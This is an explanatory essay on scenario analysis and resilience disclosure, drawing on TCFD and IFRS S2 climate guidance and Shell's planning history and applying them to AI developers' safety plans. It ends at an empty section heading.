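# Scenario Analysis for Resilience Disclosure: Narratives, Numbers and AI Safety Plans

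## Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

Scenario analysis tests a plan against several different futures. The planner describes a few paths that events could take, works out how the plan would do on each, and looks for changes that would help it through the bad ones. A resilience disclosure is a public statement of how a plan fares under stated scenarios, with the assumptions behind it. Climate reporting has the longest record of such disclosures. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which the Financial Stability Board had set up, asked companies to describe how their strategies would hold up under different amounts of global warming. Developers of advanced AI also have long-range plans for keeping powerful systems safe, and outsiders want to know whether those plans would hold up.

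Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the share prospectus in which the company announced, on 10 November 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

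An investor reading the prospectus could learn from that finding what Anthropic expected, but not whether the safety plan would still work if the expectation turned out wrong. Safeguards might arrive late if progress were faster than expected, and the company might give up revenue for nothing if it were slower. To find out, the company would have to consider more than one scenario.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

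*The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (TCFD, 2017) defines a scenario as a description of a path of development that leads to a particular outcome. The path matters as much as the outcome. Governments might hold warming to 2°C through early, coordinated policy or through late, rushed action, and a coal company would fare very differently in each case. *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (TCFD, 2020) compares scenarios to movies and mere endpoints to snapshots, an analogy borrowed from two writers on planning. The writer of a scenario claims only that its events could happen and are consistent with one another.

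The example of a hypothetical AI developer helps distinguish scenarios from related techniques. The developer needs 12 months to build new safeguards. Its engineers think its models will need them after three more doublings on some measure of capability, which currently doubles every 6 months. At that rate, the safeguards will be needed in month 18, leaving a margin of 6 months. In general, the margin in months is n × d − b, where n is the number of doublings left, d is the doubling time in months and b is the build time in months. Here, that is 3 × 6 − 12 = 6.

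| Technique | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Extends past and present data, often to one most probable course | "We will need the safeguards in month 18." |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes an assumption and recalculates | If the doubling time is 5 months, the margin falls from 6 months to 3. |
| Value at risk | Estimates the financial loss over a set period at a set probability | "There is a 5% chance that our investments lose more than $40 million this year." |
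| Scenario | Describes one possible path to an outcome, causes included | AI agents take over most research, doublings speed up, and a break-in at a rival draws away the engineers who were building the safeguards. |
| Stress test | Puts the organisation through harsh, seemingly unlikely conditions to see whether it copes | The need arrives in month 9 and revenue halves. Is there enough cash to hold back releases until month 12? |
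| Reverse stress test | Starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it | The safeguards come too late if the doubling time drops below 4 months, or if building takes more than 18. |

A scenario changes several connected things together, whereas a sensitivity analysis changes one number and holds the rest fixed. For example, the AI agents that shorten the doubling time might also help to build the safeguards, so a writer who changes the doubling time has to consider the safeguards too. High, medium and low versions of one forecast therefore make a poor set of scenarios. The TCFD warns that companies using three scenarios tend to produce such a set, because they treat the middle one as probable and arrange the others around it.

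Stress tests come mainly from finance, where they check whether a firm has the capital, earnings or cash to get through a bad period. The TCFD treats stress tests and reverse stress tests as special types of scenario. It also includes the reference scenario, a business-as-usual path against which the others are compared. For the invented developer, that path is steady progress to month 18. A reverse stress test is useful in a report for outsiders because the developer doesn't have to persuade them that any particular future is likely. It can tell them that the plan fails if the doubling time is under 4 months, and they can judge how likely that is.

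### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An analyst needs a source for the probability in a value-at-risk figure. Most later writers start from a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, the spread of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. Uncertainty applies when a situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group. For example, there are no statistics on past occasions when AI began to speed up its own development.

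Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, use the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces act on one another;
- the probabilities to put on the model's uncertain quantities;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

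The invented developer faces all of these problems. Its advisers may disagree about whether capability grows by steady doublings or accelerates because each gain speeds the next. Advisers who share a model may still assign different probabilities to a doubling time of under 4 months. People who agree on the probabilities may disagree about how bad a month without safeguards would be, compared with a month's delay to a useful medical product. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the same list and includes stakeholders as well as experts among the people who may disagree. This suits disclosure, since most readers of disclosures are stakeholders.

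The odds also depend on what people do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the size of the danger. Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about any long-range plan, since people in the future will make their own decisions. An analyst can still give separate odds for each choice, but everyone would then have to accept many more figures.

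### When an average misleads

In standard decision analysis, the planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds the results to get the option's expected value. The planner then chooses the option with the best expected value. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold, but they argue that some of those assumptions fail for long-range problems.

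Suppose the developer's advisers disagree. One camp trusts the steady doublings and expects the need for safeguards in month 18, while the other thinks AI is about to accelerate its own development and expects it in month 6. If the two camps get equal weight, the expected date is month 12, exactly when the safeguards will be ready. This makes the plan look fine, if a little tight, even though neither camp expects the need to arise in month 12. The safeguards will be six months early if the first camp is right and six months late if the second is, leaving the models without them in the meantime.

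A good decision analyst would average consequences rather than dates. Suppose that on the fast path, six months without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and that the developer could avoid this by spending the equivalent of 30 units on more engineers to finish by month 6. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of the fast path is above 30%. If one adviser puts that chance at 60% and another at 10%, the average is 35% and the developer should hire. If a third adviser also says 10%, the average drops to about 27% and the developer should not. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the decision depends on which advisers the developer consults.

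Lempert and colleagues describe the same problem in climate policy, where researchers elicit probability distributions from leading experts and run them through models that link the economy to the climate. They credit this work with insights, including a better understanding of the trade-off between early and delayed action. But experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and contending parties reliably choose the probabilities that favour the policy they already want.

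The problem is worse for disclosure than for private planning. Knight observed that the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect the conduct of a person facing a single case, who turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it. A board can likewise settle on 35% and hire the engineers. But outside readers have their own views about the fast path, and some reason to wonder whether the board picked a figure that suited it. They can make better use of the plan's margin in each future and the point at which the plan fails. Robust decision methods, which search for plans that do reasonably well across a great many futures, start from the same idea. Without probabilities, though, a reader who sees three scenarios side by side cannot tell whether the company gives the worst of them a one-in-three chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

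### Two kinds of plan

Resilience is a plan's capacity to withstand or adapt to change and still do its job. The TCFD applies the word to a business or investment strategy that remains effective under "most situations and conditions", so a strategy can be resilient even if it would fail in some scenarios. Its 2017 recommendations ask companies to describe how resilient their strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one that limits warming to 2°C or less. The oil company ConocoPhillips, for example, tests its assets and possible investments against scenarios with different cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and uses the weaknesses it finds to decide where to spend capital. According to the TCFD (2022) notes for non-financial groups, companies are not being asked for a financial forecast, which scenario analysis is unsuited to producing, and can instead indicate a direction or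 a range.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer must strengthen its protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies and finds such thresholds in nine. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at that time was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since,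 with a full rewrite in February 2026, according to the version history on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026). In April 2026 it clarified that the AI research threshold, which later appeared in the prospectus, refers to a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

A developer that uses a capability threshold does not need to forecast dates, because a test result triggers the safeguards whenever it comes. The developer still assumes that engineers will have enough time between the warning and the danger to build what the policy requires. If capability jumps, they may have no time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's published assessment of the dangers its models pose, lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly as developers train larger models.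 A resilience disclosure for a safety framework would have to include that possibility as a scenario and work out what would happen under the plan.

### Words or numbers

A scenario can be a narrative, a set of numbers, or a mix of both. A narrative can show why one event leads to another and can include events that equations leave out, such as a political upheaval. Lempert and colleagues think nothing is better than narratives at helping people imagine a future unlike the present. However, they consider any choice of three or four from the endless possible narratives ultimately arbitrary, and they cite psychological research showing that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories in which small changes accumulate. Narratives from different companies are also hard to compare and hard to check. People who write AI scenarios are probably as prone to the preference for dramatic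 events as anyone, and may describe a sudden breakthrough while neglecting a slow decline in the quality of oversight.

Publishing numbers solves much of that. Once the invented developer has published its doubling time and build time, any reader can redo the subtraction, try other values, or compare the result with a competitor's. But the formula has no term for a sudden jump, so it cannot produce one, whatever doubling time the analyst tries.

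World3 was the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome. In its runs, economic growth tended to outstrip the planet's resources and end in collapse. Lempert and colleagues trace that tendency to four assumptions: growth is exponential, nature limits resources and the absorption of pollution, society receives and acts on warnings late, and overuse lowers the limits further. Economists objected that the model had no prices, which in a real market would rise as a resource ran short and push people to use less of it or find a substitute. More runs or more precise calculations would not have answered this objection, because it concerned the model's structure.

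Narratives can include causes and surprises but are harder to compare and check than numbers, which are only as good as the model that produces them. The TCFD faces a similar trade-off between public scenarios and a company's own. Investors tend to find a company's own scenarios less transparent and harder to compare, but the public ones, which researchers write for policy at a global scale, are often too coarse to help a company learn much about itself.

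It advises writing a sound narrative first and then quantifying it, because investors expect figures in the end. It also warns that focusing too much on quantification in early discussions can hinder strategic thinking. Quantification also takes longer than writing the narrative. At one large multinational that advised the TCFD, the equivalent of two full-time staff spent one to three months on the narratives and another two to twelve months quantifying parts of them.

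## What the climate disclosure guidance asks companies to report

A company that has to tell investors how its strategy would hold up under climate change works mainly from three documents. The first two, a technical supplement from 2017 and longer guidance for non-financial companies from 2020, are the TCFD's advice on carrying out its 2017 recommendations. The TCFD makes clear in the 2020 guidance that nothing in it alters or adds to those recommendations. The third, *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), is a reporting standard from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) that turns much of the advice into rules.

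All three deal with two kinds of risk. Transition risks come from the shift to a low-carbon economy, such as a carbon tax or a fall in demand for coal. Physical risks come from the changing climate, such as floods and heatwaves. A hypothetical cement maker faces both because its kilns emit 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and will last for decades, and its main quarry is beside a river.

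### Six steps

In 2017 the TCFD laid out the work in six steps:

1. Set up governance. Make scenario analysis part of strategic planning or risk management, and put a board committee in charge of it.
2. Work out which climate risks and opportunities are material, or could become so.
3. Choose a range of scenarios that suits those risks.
4. Evaluate what each scenario would do to the company's strategy and finances, including its costs, revenues and supply chain.
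5. Identify realistic responses, such as a change of business model or an investment in new technology.
6. Document the process, and be ready to disclose the inputs, assumptions, methods, results and possible responses.

The results of a scenario analysis can depend on who takes part. The UK's accounting and audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has studied how companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, produce their climate scenario analyses and how the process shapes the results. It looked at which departments take part and when, how they select scenarios and model impacts, and which committees approve the analysis. In its 2020 guidance, the TCFD suggests that companies describe their own process, including the roles of the board, senior managers and outside experts.

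In the second step, "material" means roughly "important enough to affect an investor's decision". The TCFD left the exact test to existing reporting rules. It added only that companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue in four groups of non-financial industries should consider publishing the information outside their financial filings, even when they judge it immaterial.

### Choosing the scenarios

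For the third step, the TCFD set one minimum, which is that the range has to include a 2°C scenario, meaning an emissions path with a certain probability of limiting warming to around 2°C above pre-industrial levels. It chose that level because governments had already committed to it. It also suggested other scenarios, such as one in which countries deliver their pledged emissions cuts, a business-as-usual scenario with more warming, and one centred on physical damage. By 2020 the TCFD was advising companies to use 1.5°C as their "2°C or lower" scenario when they assess transition risks.

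A 2°C scenario is not enough by itself, because strict climate policy tends to bring more transition risk and less physical risk, while weak policy tends to do the reverse. If the cement maker tested only a 2°C path, it would learn a lot about carbon prices but little about the physical risks to its quarry.

The TCFD also recommends exploratory scenarios for assessing resilience and normative ones for setting targets. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and lead to several different futures, while normative scenarios start from a preferred future and work back to the steps needed to reach it. Suppose the cement maker has promised net-zero emissions by 2050. A normative scenario would help it plan the replacement of its kilns, but would not show how it would cope if governments took a different course. A published net-zero plan can easily be mistaken for a resilience test, so a reviewer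 should check which of the two it is.

The 2017 recommendations don't specify how many scenarios a company should use. The 2020 guidance suggests three or four once a company has some practice. Many beginners use two, at opposite ends of the temperature range, and then tend to treat one as good for the company and the other as bad. Companies that use three tend to produce a high, a medium and a low one, which the TCFD thinks a fourth may prevent.

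One of the guidance's own examples comes close to the problem. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk describes how it chose three public scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which lead to warming by 2100 of 3.2–4.5°C with no change in emissions, 0.9–2.3°C with deep cuts, and something in between. These scenarios are useful because researchers everywhere use them and have published a great deal of climate data for them. But the three differ mainly in how much the world emits, and a company could run all of them without considering, for instance, a sudden change in the law.

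Companies need a time horizon long enough for the scenarios to differ noticeably, but over a very long period the uncertainty can be too great for the analysis to be useful. They typically look at least ten years ahead. The TCFD advises them to consider how long their main assets will last, so a five-year corporate plan is much too short for a cement maker whose kilns run for decades. It also advises them to use the dates that climate policymakers use, such as 2030 and 2050.

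### Orderly and disorderly pathways

Many paths lead to the same temperature. The TCFD shows a range of emissions pathways consistent with 2°C, drawn from 408 different scenarios.

Most global scenarios follow what the TCFD calls an orderly pathway, in which the climate changes smoothly and governments coordinate their policies worldwide and apply them at once. Modellers assume this to keep the problem manageable, not as a realistic prediction. On a disorderly pathway, governments delay or act separately, a new technology disrupts a market, or opinion and the law shift abruptly. The 2020 guidance gives a reason to expect a disorderly pathway. National commitments at the time pointed to warming of 2.7–3.5°C by the end of the century, so governments would have to change their policies to meet the Paris Agreement. Nobody knew whether they would do so early and together or late and in a rush.

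Suppose the cement maker earns $150 million a year before paying for its emissions. On an orderly path, the carbon price rises by $6 a tonne each year and reaches $60 in year 10. The bill is then $120 million, which leaves the company $30 million even if it has changed nothing, and it has had years to prepare. On a disorderly path, governments do nothing for seven years and then introduce a price of $90 in year 8. The bill is $180 million, and the company loses $30 million that year. Both paths could end at 2°C, so a reader who learns only that the company tested "a 2°C scenario" cannot tell which path it tested.

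Physical climate change could also be disorderly, because the climate system may have tipping points, thresholds where a small further change has large and possibly irreversible effects. The TCFD asks companies to consider both kinds of disorder in some of their scenarios, where they matter to the business. Beginners can start from published global scenarios, but these are not "plug and play", so companies need to understand the assumptions behind them.

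It also describes an alternative to building scenarios around a temperature target. The Dutch central bank, for example, built an energy transition stress test that starts from policy and technology outcomes and doesn't specify a temperature. This approach may suit a company that worries mainly about a sudden change in the rules.

### Disclosing the inputs

The TCFD sorts the inputs that a company should consider disclosing into three groups:

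- parameters, such as the discount rate, economic growth and population;
- assumptions, such as future climate policy, the spread of new technologies, the energy mix and the prices of key commodities;
- analytical choices, such as the scenarios, the time horizons, the models and data, and how much of the business the analysis covers.

These assumptions can change the result substantially. The discount rate, for example, determines how much a future loss counts today. At 3% a year, a loss of $100 million in 20 years counts as about $55 million now, and at 8% as about $21 million. Two companies with identical kilns and scenarios could therefore publish very different losses, so the TCFD also wants to see how sensitive the results are to the key assumptions. If a company uses a carbon price, it should explain how the price changes over time, which regions and sectors the price covers, and whether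 the company assumes a tax or a trading scheme.

The TCFD doubted from the start that investors would be able to compare companies directly, because each company could choose from so many variables and methods. It therefore asked companies to be open about their choices. The 2020 guidance takes the same approach, asking companies to focus for now on explaining their process, assumptions and outcomes clearly enough for outsiders to understand. Readers can then compare how two companies reached their results, but probably not the results themselves.

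### When to put numbers on a scenario

The 2017 supplement matches methods to a company's experience with scenario analysis. A company new to it can start with narratives, or storylines, that help its managers explore how climate change might affect the business. As it gains experience, it adds figures to illustrate the pathways and outcomes. Companies with long experience may go on to larger data sets and quantitative models, either their own or a supplier's.

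The TCFD's advice depends on a company's exposure as well as its experience. It wrote that companies that climate change is likely to affect significantly "should consider some level of quantitative scenario analysis". This is awkward for the cement maker if it is heavily exposed but has never written a scenario, because its inexperience is a reason to use storylines instead. "Some level" lets it do both, but the TCFD did not say how much quantitative analysis would be enough.

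The 2020 guidance advises companies, "Do not rush to quantification". A company that hurries may end up with complex models, mostly built by outsiders, before it has thought through the story the models should follow. Models can also be too precise for the purpose, especially at the level of a single company. But the guidance still calls quantification "a necessary goal in a mature process", because managers need figures to run the strategy.

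These are consistent because the TCFD intends them as steps to follow in order, with the narrative before the numbers. In a middle stage, between the narrative and the detailed models, the company gives only the direction or order of magnitude of the impacts. The cement maker would first explain how a late carbon price might come about, then say that such a price could wipe out a year's earnings, and only then publish the $180 million figure.

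The pair is a weak demand on companies, though. The TCFD neither defines "mature" nor sets a deadline, so a company can say every year that its process is still young. The start of the same chapter also advises companies to quantify a scenario "if necessary", which is much softer than calling it a necessary goal. Outsiders cannot tell a company that is waiting for better data from one that has calculated a bad number and would rather not publish it. A preparer could easily clear this up by stating which stage the work has reached and when the next one is due.

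Precision depends on the time horizon as well as on experience. The TCFD accepts that a company using scenarios alone can indicate only the direction or rough size of a change in items such as capital spending or revenue. Figures become firmer as a strategy turns into projects and budgets, so investors can expect less precision about the more distant future. The 2020 guidance sets out four bands, illustrated below with invented statements from a cement maker.

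| Years ahead | What the company can give | What the cement maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Actual or estimated effects on current revenues, costs, budgets, assets and liabilities | "Flooding at our quarry cost $3 million this year." |
| 2–5 | Projected returns on specific planned responses | "Converting one kiln should return 9% a year at a carbon price of $30 a tonne." |
| 5–10 | Broad estimates of shifts in capital spending | "About a third of our capital budget will move from repairing kilns to replacing them." |
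| More than 10 | A broad picture of possible financial paths | "If carbon prices rise late and fast, we will earn much less until new kilns are running." |

The TCFD suggests that a company cover the whole range in each report. It also recommends reverse stress tests to find the outer limits of the financial impact, which partly avoid the problem of distance. A carbon price of $75 a tonne would wipe out the cement maker's earnings, because its 2 million tonnes would cost $150 million. The company can publish that price without knowing whether it will arrive in 5 years or 25, as long as it adds that the figure assumes today's kilns and earnings.

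### Reporting on resilience

In the last step, the company explains what its scenario analysis means for its strategy. The TCFD divides resilience into three characteristics. Resistance is the capacity to keep performance at the desired level while conditions change. Recovery is the time performance takes to return to that level after a setback. Robustness is the probability that the business will not cross an undesirable, possibly irreversible, threshold.

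The cement maker has poor resistance on the disorderly path, where its profit of $150 million becomes a loss of $30 million. If it needs four years to replace its kilns, recovery takes about four years. Its robustness depends on whether the loss would break the terms of its loans and put it out of business. A company can have one of these qualities without another. A large cash reserve would help the cement maker survive but wouldn't bring its earnings back any sooner, so a lender learns very little from the word "resilient" alone.

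Defining robustness as a probability is a problem because scenarios come without probabilities. A company that has tested its strategy against four scenarios can't calculate its chance of crossing the threshold, but it can report in which of the four it would do so. That is closer to what robust decision methods are meant to find.

The TCFD's list of what to publish has two halves. On the scenarios, a company should consider giving:

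- a short description of each narrative, with its time horizon and endpoint, and the reasons for thinking that the set covers the plausible risks;
- the source of the scenarios, in-house or external, and the method;
- the driving forces, and why they matter to this company;
- the main inputs and constraints;
- the pathways, and the assumptions about how they develop;
- the implications for the strategy, such as a shift in demand or a change in energy sources.

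A company can explain which strategic options it considered, which it chose and what they will cost, and whether it may change its business model. It can also describe how resilient and flexible management believes the strategy is, where the uncertainties lie, and how the company watches for change, including through signposts. The 2020 guidance lists twelve quality checks for the narratives, which a preparer can run before publishing.

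Both parts matter because many companies had published only one. Some analysed their climate risks but gave no strategy for dealing with them, while others described a strategy but left out the scenarios behind it. The TCFD asks companies to start by asking what they should withhold, rather than what the rules oblige them to report, and to treat confidentiality as a narrow exception.

### What IFRS S2 requires

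Paragraph 22 of the ISSB's IFRS S2 requires a company that applies the standard to use scenario analysis to assess its climate resilience, in a way that is commensurate with its circumstances. The company can report any figures as single amounts or ranges.

The company has to publish its assessment and an account of how and when it did the analysis. The assessment covers what the analysis means for the strategy and business model, how the company would need to respond, and which significant uncertainties it considered. Because the ISSB defines resilience as a capacity to adjust, it asks for detail on what money the company has available and how flexibly it can use it, whether it can redeploy, upgrade or close its assets, and how its climate-related investments will affect it. Much of the account of the analysis repeats the TCFD's list, including the scenarios and their sources, the time horizons,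 the operations covered, and the key assumptions about policy, the economy, energy and technology.

The ISSB does not require companies to use any particular scenario. A company must report whether it used a diverse range of scenarios and whether any of them matched the latest international climate agreement, but it may answer no to both. It must have a reasonable basis for its choice. In one of the ISSB's examples, a company in a country that regulates emissions might choose a scenario of an orderly transition. Three years earlier, the TCFD's voluntary guidance had urged caution about this sort of pathway, so the ISSB's binding standard is looser on this point.

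The guidance is stricter about numbers. Whether an approach is commensurate depends on the company's exposure to climate risks and opportunities, and on the skills, capabilities and resources available to it. A company with high exposure and the means to do the work must use a more advanced quantitative approach. If it has high exposure but lacks the means, it may begin with narratives, but the ISSB expects it to build up to numbers over time. A company with little exposure can use a simpler approach, since its investors would gain less from an elaborate model.

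The ISSB also limits how far a company can use a lack of skills or scenarios as an excuse. A company with money can invest in the skills it lacks, and companies in industries where scenario analysis is established, such as mining, should already have them. The ISSB always counts free public scenarios from authoritative sources as available.

A separate group of paragraphs covers the expected financial effects of each climate risk. A company may leave out figures for a risk if it cannot separate that risk's effects from others, if the uncertainty would make a figure useless, or if it lacks the skills or resources to produce one. It must then explain why, name the lines in its accounts that the risk is likely to affect, and give a combined figure for several risks if that would be useful.

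The ISSB's *Using scenario analysis to assess climate resilience* (2023), a staff paper for a January 2023 board meeting, explains why a company may use words instead of numbers. It gives the staff's view, not the board's. The staff proposed a test from existing accounting standards, under which a company considers all the reasonable and supportable information that it can get without undue cost or effort. They described this as a floor and a ceiling, since a company may not ignore or invent information but need not search exhaustively. A company can meet the test with words or numbers. The staff repeated the TCFD's warning against focusing too much on figures, and added that without a clear narrative, quantifying may only "put an ever-finer point on an ineffective tool". They also thought that a company could not leave something out merely because it was unlikely, which should keep sudden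 shocks in the analysis.

I find the argument convincing for a company's first attempt but less so for its fifth, by which time it should have a clear narrative. The final standard partly allows for this, since it accepts qualitative information as a reasonable basis for the assessment but notes that quantitative information will often make the assessment more robust.

The staff raised an objection to their own proposal. A company's exposure determines how thorough its scenario analysis should be, but companies also use scenario analysis to find out how exposed they are. A company that does a brief analysis may find little risk and conclude that a brief analysis was enough. The staff replied that risk management is iterative and that each round should refine the last. This works for a company that wants to know how exposed it is, but the main check on one that doesn't is the separate duty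 to describe how it identifies and assesses its climate risks, which at least shows readers how thorough its analysis was.

A company must update its scenario analysis at least as often as its strategic planning cycle, which might run for three to five years, but it must reassess its resilience every year. Suppose the cement maker runs its scenarios in 2026 and next plans to do so in 2029. In its 2027 report it can repeat its description of the scenarios, but if a government has announced a carbon tax in the meantime, it must report how the tax affects its resilience. Climate policy may change slowly enough for this schedule to work. The invented AI developer's measure of capability doubles every 6 months, so it would double six times in a three-year cycle, and by the end the scenarios would no longer describe the technology the company had.

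The standard is written for investors, lenders and other creditors. It covers climate risks that could affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Damage to anyone else counts only if it could affect the company in one of those ways. A developer's safety plan exists largely to protect other people, so a developer that copied paragraph 22 would have to widen its scope.

In December 2025, the ISSB amended the greenhouse gas emissions requirements in IFRS S2. One change lets a bank leave out derivatives when it counts the emissions linked to its investments. The requirement for scenario analysis remains in place. Only a government, regulator or stock exchange can make the standard mandatory, and each can adopt it whole, change it or ignore it. A company preparing a disclosure in late 2026 therefore has to start with the local rule.

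## Writing a narrative scenario that tests a plan

A company that follows the TCFD's advice writes its narrative before it calculates anything, so it needs to know what makes a narrative useful. Even a consistent, carefully researched scenario can leave managers with nothing to decide. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell learned this in the early 1970s, when they wrote three sets of scenarios in three years and found serious faults in the first two. Pierre Wack, the economist who led them, gives the fullest account in *Scenarios* (1985).

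### From a question to a story

The TCFD's 2020 guidance starts with a focal question, which ties the scenarios to a decision. The cement maker might ask, "Should we replace our two oldest kilns by 2035 or keep repairing them?" If it asked instead what climate change will do to the cement industry, the team would have no way to decide which facts to leave out.

The team then lists the driving forces, the outside factors that act over a period of time and have a lasting influence on the outcome. Heavier winter rainfall is a driving force, but a flood at the quarry is a shock. A common checklist covers social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces, which helps keep a team of engineers from listing only technology.

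Next, the team ranks the forces by how much they could affect the company and how uncertain that effect is. Everyone at the cement maker might agree that low-carbon cement will get cheaper but disagree about whether builders will buy it. The force is then predictable but its effect is not, so the team would rank it as uncertain. As a practical test of uncertainty, the TCFD suggests checking whether the company's own experts can agree on the outcome.

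Forces with a large and fairly certain effect go into every scenario. Forces with a large but uncertain effect vary between scenarios, and the TCFD suggests limiting them to, say, a quarter of the list. The top two uncertain forces become the axes of a two-by-two grid, with a scenario in each cell. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, built its grid from whether the world meets its climate targets and whether the transition is orderly. One cell is "Hot House World", where emissions keep rising. Another is "Too Little, Too Late", where physical damage triggers a disorderly transition that still misses the targets.

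The team still has to work out the scenario logic, which is the chain of causes and effects in each cell, and turn it into a storyline. One method that the TCFD passes on is to write a paragraph for each scenario and expand it to a page or two, with a beginning, a middle and an end, and actors who have motives. In the cement maker's disorderly scenario, for example, governments might put off carbon pricing for seven years because fuel is already expensive. A run of crop failures then brings new parties to power, and they immediately set a price of $90 a tonne. Banks stop lending against old kilns, so the company cannot borrow to replace them when it needs to. A table of carbon prices would not have revealed this loss of credit, which matters most if the company's plan relied on borrowing.

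### Scenarios that were sound "as numbers"

Since 1965 Shell had used a worldwide planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed business would continue much as before. An experimental study of the year 2000 then suggested that expansion could not continue and that power in the oil market would shift from buyers to sellers. Shell asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to try looking 15 years ahead.

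While working for Shell's French company, Wack used a grid much like the one the TCFD now recommends. One axis was whether the supply of natural gas would be large or small. The other was whether European rules would force the French government to liberalise its oil policy, which then favoured national companies. Wack found that the four resulting scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Writing them up in the usual detail would also have nearly quadrupled the planners' work.

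In 1971 the central planners tried again with four quantified futures:

- a surprise-free scenario, which they took almost whole from the old planning system;
- a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, with slower economic growth and weaker demand for oil as a result;
- economic growth at half the surprise-free rate, with protective tariffs and less trade;
- more use of coal and nuclear energy at the expense of oil.

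Each scenario was internally consistent, and together they covered a wide range. Wack judged them "OK as numbers", but top management could do nothing with them.

These managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling a site that might be dry. They could exercise judgement about drilling because they had geological theory, comparisons with similar sites and ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them no similar basis for judgement. Wack calls such scenarios "first-generation". They help planners understand a situation and ask better questions, and Wack thinks it is almost impossible to skip them. The decision scenarios that follow have to change what managers assume about how the world works.

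The TCFD's twelve quality checks show how a set of scenarios can be well made and still fail. The last column has the results for the 1971 scenarios, as Wack describes them.

| Check | What the narrative needs | Shell's 1971 set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time horizon | An end date far enough in the future | Yes, 1985 |
| 2. Focal question | A clear question or decision | Wack names none |
| 3. Driving forces | Outside causes of change that bear on the question | Yes: taxes, growth, rival fuels |
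| 4. Scenario logic | Causes and effects that fit together | Yes |
| 5. Pathways | A course from the present to the outcome | Yes, as yearly figures |
| 6. Uncertainties | What could go differently, and why | Only the obvious ones |
| 7. Storyline | One account that joins events, causes and effects | Thin |
| 8. Plausibility | Events that could happen | Apparently, until the planners studied the producers |
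| 9. Distinctiveness | Different assumptions about the main forces | Yes |
| 10. Consistency | The same logic across the scenarios | Yes |
| 11. Relevance | Insight into the company's decisions | No |
| 12. Challenge | A test of conventional wisdom | Not enough to change any decision |

The TCFD lists the checks without ranking them, so a preparer could pass most of them and feel reassured. A reviewer with little time should start with relevance and challenge, which the Shell set failed. Plausibility is the hardest for an outsider to check, because it can take months of research to find out that an ordinary-looking scenario is impossible.

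### Sorting out what has already happened

Shell's planners next researched what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

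To find the equivalent in oil, the planners studied the producing countries one at a time and asked what each government would want. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for the first five years, because the industry would find more oil than it pumped, and to shrink for the next five. Iran would then do better to raise prices than output, and Wack remarks that in Iran's position "we would behave the same way". Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Oil companies' reasoning implied that the Saudis would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the planners concluded that the government could not in good conscience do so.

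They then sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and by their capacity to absorb the income. No country had plenty of both, so none had both the means and the motive to keep increasing its supply of cheap oil. Meanwhile, demand for imports was growing faster every year. Japan's economy was expanding by 11 or 12% a year, and its use of oil by about 20%.

Shell's planners could reject the surprise-free scenario because it required producers to act against their own interests for years. In the French grid and the 1971 set, they had varied the uncertainties without finding out which were real. The TCFD tells companies to separate predictable effects from uncertain ones before drawing the grid, but a rushed team can do this in an afternoon by voting. The planners had to learn each producer's finances before they could say what was certain.

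### Disruption, miracles and phantoms

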